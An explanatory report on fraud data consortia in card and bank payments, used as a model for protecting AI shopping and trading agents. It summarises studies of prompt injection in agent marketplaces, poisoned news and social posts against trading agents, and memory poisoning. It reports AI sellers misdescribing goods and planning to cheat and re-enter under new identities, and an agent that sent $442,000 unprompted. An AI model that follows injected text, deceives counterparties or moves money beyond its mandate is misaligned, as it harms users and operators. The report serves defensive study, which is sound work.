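# Fraud data consortia in banking and payments as a model for protecting AI agents from exploitation

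## How a payment is approved and why fraud crosses banks

A fraud data consortium is a group of institutions that pool data about fraud under common rules. Banks, card networks and payment firms have built many of them, because a thief who cheats one bank's customers usually goes on to cheat another's, and a warning from a bank that lost money early is very useful to the next one. Some consortia pool payment records, while others pool reports of losses or lists of accounts that received stolen money.

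AI agents, programs that can shop, negotiate and pay with little supervision, have begun to do business for people and firms, and a trick that works on one may well work on another. Whether the people who run these agents could warn one another as banks do depends on details of the payment system, above all on who holds which data when somebody pays.

### One card payment

When a customer buys shoes for $80 with a card, four other parties take part. The merchant is the shop. The acquirer is the bank or processor that brings the shop into the card network. The issuer is the bank that gave the customer the card. The network, such as Visa or Mastercard, connects the acquirer and the issuer. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013) reports how Mastercard officials explained this arrangement to US Federal Reserve analysts. Mastercard deals with banks rather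 than issuing cards or signing contracts with shops itself. Each bank is responsible to Mastercard for the customers or merchants it brings in.

The steps, which the Government of Canada's *How card payment transactions work* sets out for shopkeepers, run like this:

1. The shop's terminal sends the amount and the card details to the acquirer.
2. The acquirer passes the request to the network, which routes it to the issuer.
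3. The issuer checks that the card is valid, that the account is open and in good standing, and that it has $80 of money or credit available. Fraud controls run at several points along the way, among them a risk score, which is a number that estimates how likely the payment is to be fraudulent.
4. The issuer approves or declines, and its answer goes back through the network to the shop.

This exchange is the authorization. Mastercard put its network's average response time at 130 milliseconds in its 2012 annual report.

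Money moves only after a payment is approved. For most credit card payments, the shop stores its approved sales and sends them to its acquirer in a batch, usually at least once a day. The network sorts the batches by issuer and calculates what each issuer owes and each acquirer is due, and then the banks settle. When the customer types a PIN, one message is generally used for both authorization and the later sorting, at least outside Europe.

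The authorization message is short and rigidly formatted. A sample Visa request for a £1 purchase in *Authorization samples*, which the card processor Paymentology publishes for software developers, includes the date and time to the second, the amount and currency, the merchant's name and address, a note that the customer used the card's chip, and a four-digit code for the merchant's line of business. Visa's *Merchant Data Standards Manual* (2025) requires the merchant's details to stay consistent throughout a transaction. This matters a lot for pooling data, because purchases in Lisbon and Lima arrive with the same fields and a computer can compare them without converting them first.

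### One bank transfer

In a card payment, the shop's side asks the customer's bank for money, whereas in a bank transfer the payer's side sends it. *How do bank payments work* (2016), by the British bank Monzo, follows a £50 transfer to a friend through the UK's Faster Payments system. The payer enters the friend's account number and sort code (the number that identifies a bank branch), and the payer's bank checks that the two match and that the branch accepts Faster Payments. When the payer presses send, the bank puts a hold on £50 in the account, so that nobody can spend it twice, and sends a message to the central operator. The operator uses the sort code to route the message to the friend's bank, which checks that the account is open, credits it and sends back an acknowledgement. The payer's bank then turns the hold into a debit. At the time, the banks settled only the net totals between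 them, three times each weekday, at the Bank of England.

*How Faster Payments work* describes Confirmation of Payee, a check that Pay.UK, the system's operator, launched in 2020, after Monzo wrote. It compares the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account. The same page warns that nobody can cancel a Faster Payment once it has been sent, although banks follow an agreed procedure to help recover one sent by mistake. FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service in the United States, works in a similar way. The Wisconsin Bankers Association's *The Federal Reserve's FedNow® Service Offers New Payment Options* explains that the sender's bank screens the payment by its own rules, FedNow checks the format, and the receiver's bank confirms that it intends to accept the payment.

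Each party ends up with a different slice of the facts.

| Party | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The goods, the buyer's contact details if there are any, its own sales | The buyer's purchases elsewhere |
| Acquirer | Card sales at all the merchants it serves | The same cards at other acquirers' merchants |
| Issuer | Every request on its own cards, including those it declined | Other banks' cards, and usually the goods |
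| Card network | Requests on its brand's cards, from all banks | The cardholder's salary, savings and other accounts |
| Sending bank | Its own customer's whole history, plus the payee's name and account number | What else the payee's account does |
| Receiving bank | Its own customer's whole history | Why the payer paid, and what else the payer does |
| Transfer system operator | Time, amount and account identifiers for all transfers in the system | Cash, cards, and who the customers are beyond the payment message |

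### What one bank misses

A thief with one stolen card number tries it at five online shops, each with a different acquirer. Each acquirer sees one purchase, but the issuer receives every request on its card, so it sees all five and has a fair chance of noticing the fraud. A more careful thief buys 200 card numbers from 40 different banks and tests them all at one shop with purchases of a dollar or two. The shop's acquirer sees an unusual rush of tiny sales, but each issuer sees only about five small payments among millions. If a thief spreads the fraud across many cards and many shops, each acquirer and issuer sees little of it, and only the network sees all the requests.

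Transfers are worse in this respect. In push payment fraud, called "authorised push payment" (APP) fraud in Britain, a thief tricks the victim into sending the money. S&P Global's *Banks, Merchants Highlight Collaboration, Data sharing to Fight Fraud* (2025) puts British losses at £450 million in 2024. The thief has the money sent to a mule account, a real account that receives stolen money and passes it on. Sometimes the holder knowingly takes part, or a criminal has opened the account with an invented identity.

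Suppose a caller who claims to work in a bank's security team persuades a customer of Bank A to move £9,000 to a "safe account" at Bank B. Within an hour, the money mule who holds that account sends £4,600 to Bank C and £4,300 to Bank D, where other mules withdraw the money or send it abroad. Bank A sees its customer use her own phone to make a payment she says she wants to make. Bank B sees £9,000 arrive and most of it leave, which is a known warning sign but also happens when someone sells a car and pays off two debts. Banks C and D each see one incoming payment of an unremarkable size. When the victim complains, Bank A learns that the payment was fraudulent, but the other three banks learn this only if Bank A tells them.

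Mastercard's *The rise of the mule* describes criminal groups that hold mule accounts at several institutions and split sums into small amounts so that each movement looks normal. A case study from Mastercard's payments subsidiary Vocalink, promoting a tool that traces money across banks, also says that banks lose the trail after one hop. Both companies have something to sell. *Follow the Money* (Rust, 2026), a paper for the Consumer Federation of America, reaches a similar diagnosis from the customer's side. It describes the "funnel account", which collects from victims at many sending banks and is emptied as soon as the payments settle. Rust argues that sending banks depend on the receiving bank to spot the account, so a few careless receiving banks are enough to expose everyone. By his count, reports to the US Treasury that identify a funnel account have risen fourfold since 2020.

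Researchers have to use simulated data to measure how much a bank's partial view weakens detection, because no one holds a real record of every account at every bank. *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering* (Losavio, Fenoglio et al., 2026) notes that both banks in a transfer record its amount, time, direction and currency, but neither sees the rest of the other account's activity. In a simulated banking system divided into four groups of banks, a group could see about 37% of the transactions of an outside account it dealt with. With 32 groups, it could see about 25%. Detection models that each group trained only on its own records became nearly useless as the number of groups grew.

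*GARG-AML against Smurfing* (Deprez, Baesens and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector for smurfing, a laundering method in which a criminal splits a large sum among many helpers who each pass on a small part. The detector looks at the accounts within two transfers of a customer. A single simulated bank could see on average 7% of that neighbourhood and had no reliable detection. When the 50 largest banks pooled their records, they saw 42%, and the detector did about as well as it did with complete data, though its performance was modest in both cases.

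A larger experiment gave less dramatic results. For *Project Hertha*, the Bank of England and the BIS Innovation Hub (the technology arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own) simulated a year of British retail payments, with 1.8 million accounts at eight fictional banks, 308 million transactions and 2,000 hidden money-laundering schemes. Each model could flag the 1% of accounts it rated riskiest. Banks working alone found 44% of the illicit accounts. The operator of the payment system, which had only the time, amount, purpose and pseudonymous identifiers of each transfer, found 39%. Banks that added the operator's risk scores to their own models found 49%. For types of scheme that were not in the training data, adding the scores raised the banks' detection rate from 33% to 41%.

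So the operator's view of the whole system was less useful by itself than each bank's knowledge of its own customers. Deprez and colleagues probably found a single bank so ineffective because their detector used only the pattern of who paid whom, whereas Hertha had only eight banks, each with full customer records. Pooling helped most in Hertha when a scheme ran through many accounts at many banks, in some cases doubling the accuracy. It helped much less against schemes that used few accounts or moved money partly in cash. In both experiments the researchers planted the crimes themselves, based on published descriptions of how launderers behave, and real launderers may behave differently.

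### Who runs the pools

Consortia differ in who runs them, and this affects what they can collect.

- A card network. Visa is one: it carries its members' authorization requests, and can use the traffic of all of them to judge a request to any one.
- A software vendor. The Swiss firm Vyntra sells a service called Community Scoring and Intelligence, through which its client banks share what they have learned about fraud, scams and mule accounts.
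- A company that banks own. Early Warning Services belongs to a group of large US banks, runs the Zelle payment network, and pools what member banks report about deposit accounts and their histories.
- A non-profit. Cifas, which dates from 1988, pools fraud data from British banks, telecoms companies, insurers and others.
- A public body. Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, runs COSMIC, on which financial institutions share information about customers who may be laundering money. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Bill introduced to establish platform for financial institutions to share information* reports the authority's reason for it: criminals were moving from one institution to the next because the institutions could not alert each other. The platform opened on 1 April 2024, the date of the announcement in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Launches COSMIC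 Platform* (2024).

A card network collects data automatically as it carries payments. The other four kinds depend on members to share it, either by choice or because rules require it, so their supply of data is much less secure. S&P Global notes that a consortium needs considerable scale to be useful, and that banks hesitate over privacy law and helping competitors. In late 2024, Ireland's government committed to a shared fraud database that had been under discussion for years, but the database still did not exist by August 2025.

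### When the customer is an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. A shopping agent, for instance, may search for a product, negotiate the price and pay without a person approving each step. An agent's operator is the person or firm that deploys it and bears its losses. Such agents have already lost money in trials, and some of the losses involved no fraud in the ordinary sense. This report therefore uses the broader term "exploitation", which means taking value from an agent through a repeatable trick or a flaw in its choices, whether or not anyone breaks a law.

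The cleanest example comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent with inconsistent preferences, that leaves it poorer and otherwise where it began. Such preferences are easy to come by. Suppose a travel agent program compares hotels two at a time on guest rating, distance and breakfast, and prefers whichever wins on two of the three. The Alder has the best rating, middling distance and the worst breakfast. The Birch has a middling rating, the worst distance and the best breakfast. The Cedar has the worst rating, the best distance and a middling breakfast. By this sensible-looking rule the Alder beats the Birch, the Birch beats the Cedar, and the Cedar beats the Alder. The program holds a room at the Alder, and a dealer makes it three offers:

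1. Give up the Alder and $1 for the Cedar. The program prefers the Cedar, and accepts.
2. Give up the Cedar and $1 for the Birch. It accepts.
3. Give up the Birch and $1 for the Alder. It accepts again.

It now has the room it started with and $3 less. The dealer told no lies and could start over at once.

An operator who reads the program's log would probably catch this on the second or third round, much as an issuer catches five attempts on one card. But a dealer who runs the loop once on each of 10,000 agents takes $30,000, and each operator sees only three small purchases that its agent wanted to make. This closely resembles the case of the four banks, but the differences may matter more. A bargain between an agent and a seller may leave only a conversation, not a record in a standard format as a card payment does. Bank customers who lose £9,000 complain, but the operator of an agent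 that overpaid by $3 may never find out. And almost anyone can run an agent, whereas Visa and Mastercard admitted only chartered financial institutions as members in the United States when Herbst-Murphy wrote.

Payment firms have responded to their version of the problem with real-time scores, loss reports, shared lists of accounts, ways to pool data privately, and rules about who pays for a loss and who may join a consortium. Which of these would still work in a consortium of AI agent operators?

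## How AI agents buy and trade, and how they are cheated

A consortium can pool only the data its members record, so a lot depends on what records an AI agent's purchases create. In late 2026, an agent can pay through a card programme run by Visa or Mastercard, or with stablecoins, digital tokens that an issuer tries to keep worth one dollar each.

### Paying by card

Suppose Maria wants running shoes for no more than $100 and sends her agent to find them. Eco's *Mastercard Agent Pay Explained*, a vendor's guide to Mastercard's programme, describes how the agent pays. Maria enrols the agent through the bank that issued her card, and the bank asks Mastercard for an "agentic token". This is a stand-in for the card number that works only within limits Maria sets, such as a maximum per session, certain kinds of shop and an expiry time. At the checkout the agent presents the token, and the shop's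 processor sends an ordinary authorization request. Mastercard's network checks the token's limits before the shop learns whether the payment is approved. Visa also issues tokens for individual agents, so the agent never handles the card number.

The purchase therefore leaves the same kind of authorization message as any card payment, and the issuer, the acquirer and the network each have it. Card consortia already know how to read these messages, which helps anyone who wants to pool data about agents. But the message doesn't include what Maria asked for or which offers her agent turned down.

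Mastercard has developed another such record with Google, called Verifiable Intent, which Fourez (2026) announced in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*, it links the customer's identity, her instructions and the outcome in one record that is hard to alter. The Paypers' *[MPE 2026] Strategic talks* (2026) adds that the record covers her consent and the agent's actions, and that the relevant parties can see selected parts of it to resolve problems after the purchase. Because the record is designed for disputes, probably nobody will check it if Maria's agent pays $95 for shoes it could have had for $70, since that purchase fits her instructions.

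Most agent payment systems are very new. The Paypers reports that 99% of issuers can support agentic tokens, but in 2026 Mastercard was still waiting for the first agent purchases through European merchants or acquirers. The Defiant's *Visa Rolls Out AI Agent Shopping Infrastructure Globally* dates Visa's pilots in Asia-Pacific and Europe to early 2026. In April, Visa and partners such as AWS were also piloting a service that connects shops to several agent payment systems at once (Visa, 2026).

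Shops also need to tell a customer's agent from a malicious bot, and Visa released its Trusted Agent Protocol to help them do so. Forestell (2025), a Visa executive, writes in *From bot to buyer* that merchants spent decades tuning their fraud systems to catch behaviour that does not look human, and that agents' purchases often trigger them.

### Paying with stablecoins and signed mandates

An agent payment protocol is a technical standard that an AI agent uses to prove its authority to pay and to make the payment. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main ones. The simplest is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase started and which is named after 402, the web status code for "payment required". When an agent asks a server for, say, a weather forecast that costs two cents, the server replies with that code and machine-readable instructions for paying. The agent pays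 and asks again, and no person approves anything. The payment is a stablecoin transfer on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly and anyone can read. The ledger shows two account addresses, an amount and a time, but only the server's own log connects the payment to a forecast.

The payments firm Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo wrote the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which works similarly but also lets an agent open a session. The agent locks up a sum of money and sends the seller a signed voucher for each use. The vouchers stay off the blockchain, so an outsider can see the deposit and the settlement but not the individual purchases. Mao and colleagues judged MPP the most mature of these protocols in early 2026.

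Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) focuses on establishing authority through cryptographically signed "mandates". *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google developed AP2 with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. But Mao and colleagues found no widely adopted implementation in early 2026.

The platform Virtuals Protocol records much more of the deal through its standard for trade between agents, the Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP). Two agents sign their agreement, the payment and goods go into escrow, and a separate "evaluator" agent judges whether the goods meet the terms before the money moves. This helps only if nobody corrupts the evaluator. Agents on the platform had made over $3 million of trades with no escrow or checks before its developers and others proposed a wider standard of this kind, by the proposers' own unaudited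 count.

| Way of paying | Record of the purchase | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Card with an agentic token | Authorization message, and with Verifiable Intent also the instructions, consent and agent's actions | Issuer, network and acquirer; in a dispute, the relevant parties see parts of the intent record |
| AP2 | Signed mandate | The parties to the payment |
| x402 | Stablecoin transfer on a blockchain | Anyone, but only the seller's log shows what the agent bought |
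| MPP session | Deposit and settlement on a blockchain, plus signed vouchers | Anyone can see the deposit and settlement; buyer and seller have the vouchers |
| ACP | Signed agreement, escrow and evaluator's verdict | The two agents' sides and the platform |

None of these records has to include the negotiation, which may exist only in the two sides' logs and perhaps in the logs of the firms that run their models.

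### Cheated shoppers and dishonest sellers

Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a market in which AI agents bought meals and building work for imaginary customers. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music, and the agent had to find the business that offered all of them at the lowest price. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers then let some businesses cheat in the descriptions that the agents read, by inventing awards or happy customers, spreading fear about rivals, or planting text disguised as commands to the agent (prompt injection).

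Prompt injection often got the cheating business every payment made by OpenAI's GPT-4o, its freely downloadable GPT-OSS-20B, and the small Chinese model Qwen3-4B. Cheats also made more money from GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B by inventing awards and popularity. Almost nothing affected Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted too, although one alarmist injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. These models are now at least a year old, and the stronger ones resisted best, so one might hope that the problem is fading.

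In the same experiments, every model, including the strongest, such as Sonnet 4.5, favoured the first offer it received. First offers won 60 to 100% of the time, and third offers almost never won. The least lopsided case was GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, where the first offer won 60% of the time and the third 13%. A seller could exploit this without lying, by quickly offering a mediocre price. More choice did not help either. When Sonnet 4 got 100 search results instead of three in the larger restaurant market, its customers' total benefit fell by 65%.

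*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a simulated second-hand market. A hundred agents, with stock drawn from real eBay listings, traded with one another for 30 simulated days. The researchers ran three such markets, on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. They then ran copies of each market for another week, with 20 of the agents switched to a model under test. Testing five models with three sets of instructions in each market took 45 runs. The ordinary instructions told agents to describe goods truthfully and list only what they owned. Another set added sales targets and deadlines, and a hostile set told agents to take money from others, for instance by selling things they did not have.

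The table shows the share of tested sellers' deals that the platform recorded as complete even though the seller did not have the item or had overstated its condition.

| Tested model | Ordinary instructions | Hostile instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
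| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

The models differed widely in how readily they cheated on request. GPT-5.4 tried to overstate an item's condition twice under ordinary instructions and 677 times under hostile ones. GPT-5.5 tried slightly less often under hostile instructions than under ordinary ones. Average weekly earnings per tested agent rose from $20 to $33, mostly from selling goods the sellers never had.

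Some of the damage involved no thief. Under ordinary instructions, all five models sometimes promised one item to several buyers, and the deadlines raised the number of these attempts from 71 to 107.

The most worrying result for a would-be consortium is that the platform's records looked normal even when agents had hostile instructions. They showed 83% of deals as complete, compared with 86% under ordinary instructions. Buyers could inspect an item at a meeting, but in the simulation this only returned the condition that the seller had listed. In a recalculation that assumed a real inspection would expose the problem and the buyer would walk away, the hostile agents earned $18.18, barely more than the $17.65 that ordinary agents earned. Most of the profit from cheating therefore came from the buyers' inability to check, which is more hopeful than the headline figure.

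*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies AI sellers that were not told to cheat. GPT-4o, by then an old model, played both buyers and sellers, and only the seller knew an item's true quality. An honest sale of a good item earned the seller $4. Passing off a poor item as a good one earned $6 and cost the buyer $4. When asked about their plans before acting, all the sellers said they would cheat near the end of the game, when a bad rating would no longer matter, and 63.4% said they planned to return under a new identity, a familiar problem with shared blacklists. These are stated intentions, and the questions may have helped to prompt them.

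The researchers then let sellers back a description with a deposit that the buyer could claim if the description was false. Misdescribed sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, and buyers and sellers both did better. But the number of misdescribed sales without deposits varied a great deal between the five runs. In a later set of tests, where sellers could also message each other, there were fewer than ten misdescribed sales per run even without deposits.

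### Trading agents and false news

Agents also trade shares and cryptocurrency. Robinhood, an American brokerage, reported more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents by September 2026. A cheat can deceive these agents through the news they read, without negotiating with them.

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, built a trading team of GPT-4.1 agents. Analysts read news, social media and prices, researchers debated, a trader proposed a trade, and a risk manager made the final decision. The team traded four large technology stocks and bitcoin over 61 trading days in early 2026. An attack succeeded if it produced the attacker's chosen decision on a day when the team would otherwise have decided differently. Replacing a tenth of the news articles with invented ones succeeded on about a fifth of those days, and hiding instructions in a tenth of the social media posts succeeded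 on 24 to 30%. Tampering with the risk manager's input succeeded on more than 95%, but the attacker would already have to be inside the system.

Flipped decisions usually cost little money. On a simulated portfolio of $100,000, the typical successful attack on the news or social media did not change the final value, and hidden instructions reduced it by an average of $30 per attempt. A sustained attack did more harm. A version of the team that decided by majority vote had beaten a buy-and-hold strategy by about 12 percentage points, but false news erased nearly all of that lead.

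GPT-4.1 is an old model too, but *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports a similar weakness in GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Wang and Saxena gave each model 300 shares and asked what to do in 108 market situations, three times each. In half of the situations, the model also saw an unsourced headline saying that regulators were investigating the company. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw it, and Luna sold 77% of the time. Each sell order was for all or nearly all of the shares.

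The models did not always fall for hoaxes. Luna nearly always held its shares when it read two famous false reports, one from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013 and one about an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023, and it usually replied that the news needed confirmation. But it sold all its shares when it read a fake press release from 2000.

### Losses of real money

Na and colleagues cite two cases from outside the laboratory. One, listed in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI systems, is dated 18 March 2025 and involves AIXBT, a "purported" AI trading agent. Someone allegedly sent it fraudulent prompts through its dashboard, and it transferred 55.5 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, out of its wallet. If that account is right, the theft was closer to unauthorized access than to a scam that wins the victim's trust.

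In the other case, which the cryptocurrency news site Cointelegraph reported in 2026, an OpenAI employee's agent sent $442,000 to someone begging for money. Na and colleagues treat this as an unguarded action, not an attack.

A bank can reverse a card payment after a dispute, but blockchain transfers like these have no such procedure. Both cases became public because a large sum was lost at once, so they provide very little evidence of how often agents lose small amounts.

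### Practising on a copy

Someone who wants to cheat AI agents can practise beforehand on a rented commercial model, or download GPT-OSS or Qwen3 and run it privately. The failed attempts then don't appear in any operator's records. A thief with 200 stolen card numbers, by contrast, has to test them on the real card network, where somebody may notice the burst of tiny payments.

Practising an attack is useful only if the model behaves much the same from one run to the next. Na and colleagues repeated 31 of their experimental set-ups three times each, and the attacks' success rates differed by an average of only 4.2 percentage points between repetitions.

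The trick must also work under the operator's own instructions, which the cheat cannot see. To test this on Luna and DeepSeek, Wang and Saxena replaced their plain instructions with ones in the style of a trading team, including a risk manager who urged the trader to protect its capital. They also tried other bad headlines. In every combination, DeepSeek still sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20. A trick that someone has worked out on a bare copy would therefore probably work on many agents with different instructions. However, none of these researchers rehearsed a trick privately and then used it on a stranger's agent, so that part has not been demonstrated.

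### One flaw in many agents

A trick that works on one AI agent will probably work on others that use the same model. By contrast, when a caller talks one bank customer into moving her savings, the bank learns little about whether her neighbour would do the same.

Wang and Saxena simulated what this could do to a market with up to 800 agents. Each agent held 300 shares and made decisions the way one of the three real models had. After the agents saw the false headline about an investigation, the price crashed in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, it crashed in every run, whichever of the three models they used. In a market with 400 agents, the agents' owners lost 5.2% of their holdings. Someone who had bet on a fall before posting the headline would have profited without breaking into any system.

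The simulated agents were more alike than real ones would be, since they all held the same number of shares and followed the same measured behaviour. However, Wang and Saxena point out that builders of real agents copy a few published designs and use the same models and news feeds. The simulated market was about as deep as that for a thinly traded stock.

Some flaws are more widespread among models than others. A false tweet about the drug company Eli Lilly led Gemini to sell in 97% of cases, DeepSeek in 25% and Luna in none, but the preference for first offers affected every model that Bansal and colleagues tested. A report of a loss would therefore need to name the model involved, because the same report might be urgent for one operator and irrelevant to another, whereas a bank can report a mule account without describing the victim.

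### Falling for it twice

A customer who has lost £9,000 to a phone scammer will usually be more careful with later calls. But an agent often starts each task with no record of the last one, unless its operator stores one. The hotel program that lost $3 in a circle of trades, for example, would accept the same three offers again.

That follows from how such a program works, but there is little direct evidence about language models. Bansal and colleagues did not require their agents to learn from earlier purchases, so their market could not show whether a cheated agent would become wary. Na and colleagues came closer by repeating the same attack on a freshly started system, and it worked about as well each time. Nobody in these studies cheated the same agent twice, once with a memory and once without.

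An accidental test by Wang and Saxena suggests that an agent that remembers one trick may still fall for a slight variation of it. When Gemini read the false Associated Press report of 2013, which mentioned Barack Obama, it sold in 28% of cases, and most of its other replies named the hack or called the report a hoax. When the researchers changed "Barack Obama" to "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. It had apparently learned about the hoax from its training data but could not recognise it with the name changed.

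The agents in BazaarBench could search their saved histories, but new failures kept accumulating through the last ten days of each 30-day market. This is weak evidence that memory doesn't protect agents from being tricked, because many of the failures were the agents' own mistakes.

Attackers can also exploit an agent's memory. Wang and Saxena examined the published code of seven trading systems and found four that save notes and reuse them without checking what went into them. In one of these, TradingAgents, outside text could pass for a record of the agent's own earlier decision and a lesson for future ones. An operator who gives an agent a memory so that it can learn from being cheated therefore has to control what gets written to that memory.

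## Scoring each transaction against the whole network's data

An operator that saves its agent's experience can learn only from tricks already tried on that agent. Card networks can draw on much more experience. When a bank has to approve or decline a payment, the network can send it a risk score based on payments at thousands of other banks.

Visa introduced its score as CRIS and renamed it Visa Advanced Authorization in 2004. American Banker's *How Visa built out its fraud-fighting tech with machine learning* reports that the score saved the first 15 issuers $20 million in fraud losses in one year. Mastercard's equivalent is Decision Intelligence, and Stripe has a system called Radar.

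### From the shop to the issuer

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy a $100 coat online. The score takes shape in five steps:

1. The shop's authorization request reaches the network. Besides the details of the sale, it carries short codes. SoFi's *Data Elements*, a list of message fields for card issuers, includes whether the card was present, whether the payment recurs, and the result of an address check.
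2. The network adds history. Visa (2024) uses two years of the account's past payments, and a newer Visa score for online purchases also uses a profile of the merchant.
3. A model turns all this into hundreds of attributes, such as how quickly payments on the card have followed one another, and then into a single number. The network trains the model on past payments that banks later labelled as fraudulent or genuine.
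4. The network puts the score into the authorization message. Mastercard's scores run from 001, the safest, to 998. Cybersource's *ccAuthReply_emsTransactionRiskScore*, a page for software developers, shows that a two-digit reason code comes with the score, for instance for suspicious cross-border activity or a high number of transactions.
5. The issuer decides. Visa sells issuers a tool for writing rules that combine the score with more than 70 other facts about the payment. Lithic, a firm that helps companies issue cards, suggests blocking payments above a certain score and checking those in the middle range more strictly. It charges $0.0025 per score, which it says is the network's own price.

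Scoring transactions against the whole network's data helps detect thieves who test card numbers from many banks at one shop, because each transaction's score can reflect the surge of tiny payments there.

Radar works on the shop's side, so it can also use data from the checkout page. Stripe's *How we built it* gives two examples: whether the cardholder's name matches the email address, and how many cards have come from the same internet address. According to Stripe, there is a 92% chance that it has seen a card before, so Radar usually has earlier data on a shop's new customers.

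### What the companies claim

| System | Data used | Time per payment | Volume | Claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Advanced Authorization | 400 or more than 500 attributes | About a millisecond | 160 billion transactions | $26–30 billion of fraud prevented a year |
| Mastercard Decision Intelligence Pro | "One trillion data points" | Under 50 milliseconds | 143 billion transactions a year, for the original Decision Intelligence | 20% more fraud detected on average, and up to 300% |
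| Stripe Radar | More than 1,000 characteristics | Under 100 milliseconds | $1.9 trillion of payments through Stripe in 2025 | 32% less fraud on average |

These figures all come from the companies themselves, and they are not always consistent. One Visa page gives up to 400 attributes per payment, while Visa's *Risk Essentials* gives more than 500. Estimates of prevented fraud are also hard to check, because nobody can be certain that a blocked payment would have been fraudulent.

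The 20% average in Mastercard (2024) comes from "initial modelling" that the company announced before the Pro version went on sale, and its claim to have cut false positives by more than 85% also comes from its own analysis. More recently, Mastercard published a study by the research firm Forrester that found a 98% return on investment over three years, but that figure doesn't measure how much fraud the score detects.

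Stripe reports that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of good payments. In a million payments, there would be about 1,000 frauds and about 1,000 good payments that Radar blocked by mistake. So even if Radar caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be good ones.

Stripe's tools for card issuers had a worse ratio. According to a Stripe page since marked as out of date, at the setting that caught the most fraud, 10–15% of flagged payments were fraudulent and the tool caught 25–30% of all fraud. At the setting that protected approvals, 25–30% of flagged payments were fraudulent, but the tool caught only 10–15% of all fraud. Stripe put the card networks' tools at 2% on both measures, though it was comparing them with its own product.

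### When to decline

A bank can be right to refuse a payment that is probably genuine. Let p be the probability that the payment is fraudulent, A the amount, and m the cost of refusing a genuine payment.

- If the bank approves, it loses A when the payment is fraudulent. The expected loss is pA.
- If the bank declines, it loses m when the payment is genuine. The expected loss is (1 − p)m.

Declining is therefore cheaper when pA > (1 − p)m, which rearranges to p > m/(A + m).

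If wrongly refusing the $100 coat purchase costs $5, the bank should decline when the chance of fraud is above 5/105, or 4.8%. It should therefore decline at a 6% chance of fraud, even though 94 of every 100 such customers are honest. With the same $5 cost, the threshold is 33% for a $10 payment and 0.5% for a $1,000 payment.

The cost m includes the bank's lost fee and the customer's annoyance, so it is hard to measure. PaymentsJournal's *Using Artificial Intelligence, Visa Is Combatting Fraud* cites a study in which 51% of cardholders used another card after a false decline. A bank might lose some of those customers for good.

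*Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) applies the same formula to software that judges whether an edit is vandalism. In its tests, the best threshold was consistently higher than the formula's. One likely reason is that a model's raw scores are not true probabilities. A Mastercard score of 700 does not mean a 70% chance of fraud, so an issuer has to check what share of past payments with that score were fraudulent.

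The rule changes if the bank investigates a suspicious payment instead of refusing it, because the bank pays for the investigation whether or not the payment is fraudulent. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) derives a threshold of c/A for bank transfers, where c is the cost of a check and A is the amount transferred. If a check costs €10, a €1,000 transfer is worth checking once the chance of fraud exceeds 1%.

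### What a shared warning adds

Suppose that one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 999. The bank has an alert of its own that is 20 times as common on fraudulent payments as on genuine ones, which multiplies the odds by 20. The network also supplies a shared flag that multiplies them by 10. To make this concrete, say that the bank's alert appears on 40% of frauds and 2% of genuine payments, and the shared flag on 30% and 3%. In a million payments:

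| Warning | Frauds, out of 1,000 | Genuine payments, out of 999,000 | Chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's alert | 400 | 19,980 | 2.0% |
| Shared flag | 300 | 29,970 | 1.0% |
| Both, if independent | 120 | 599 | 16.7% |

The bank should approve the $100 coat if it has only one of the warnings, since the chance of fraud is then 2% or 1%, below the 4.8% threshold. It should decline if it has both. With only its own alert, the bank should decline payments above about $250. Adding the shared flag lowers that limit to $25.

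If every payment is for $100, declining those with both warnings stops $12,000 of fraud, while wrongly refusing honest customers costs about $3,000. The bank still turns away five honest customers for each thief, and the rule misses 880 of the 1,000 frauds.

### When the warnings overlap

The 17% figure holds only if the warnings are independent, meaning that a genuine payment with the bank's alert is no more likely than other genuine payments to have the shared flag, and the same is true of frauds.

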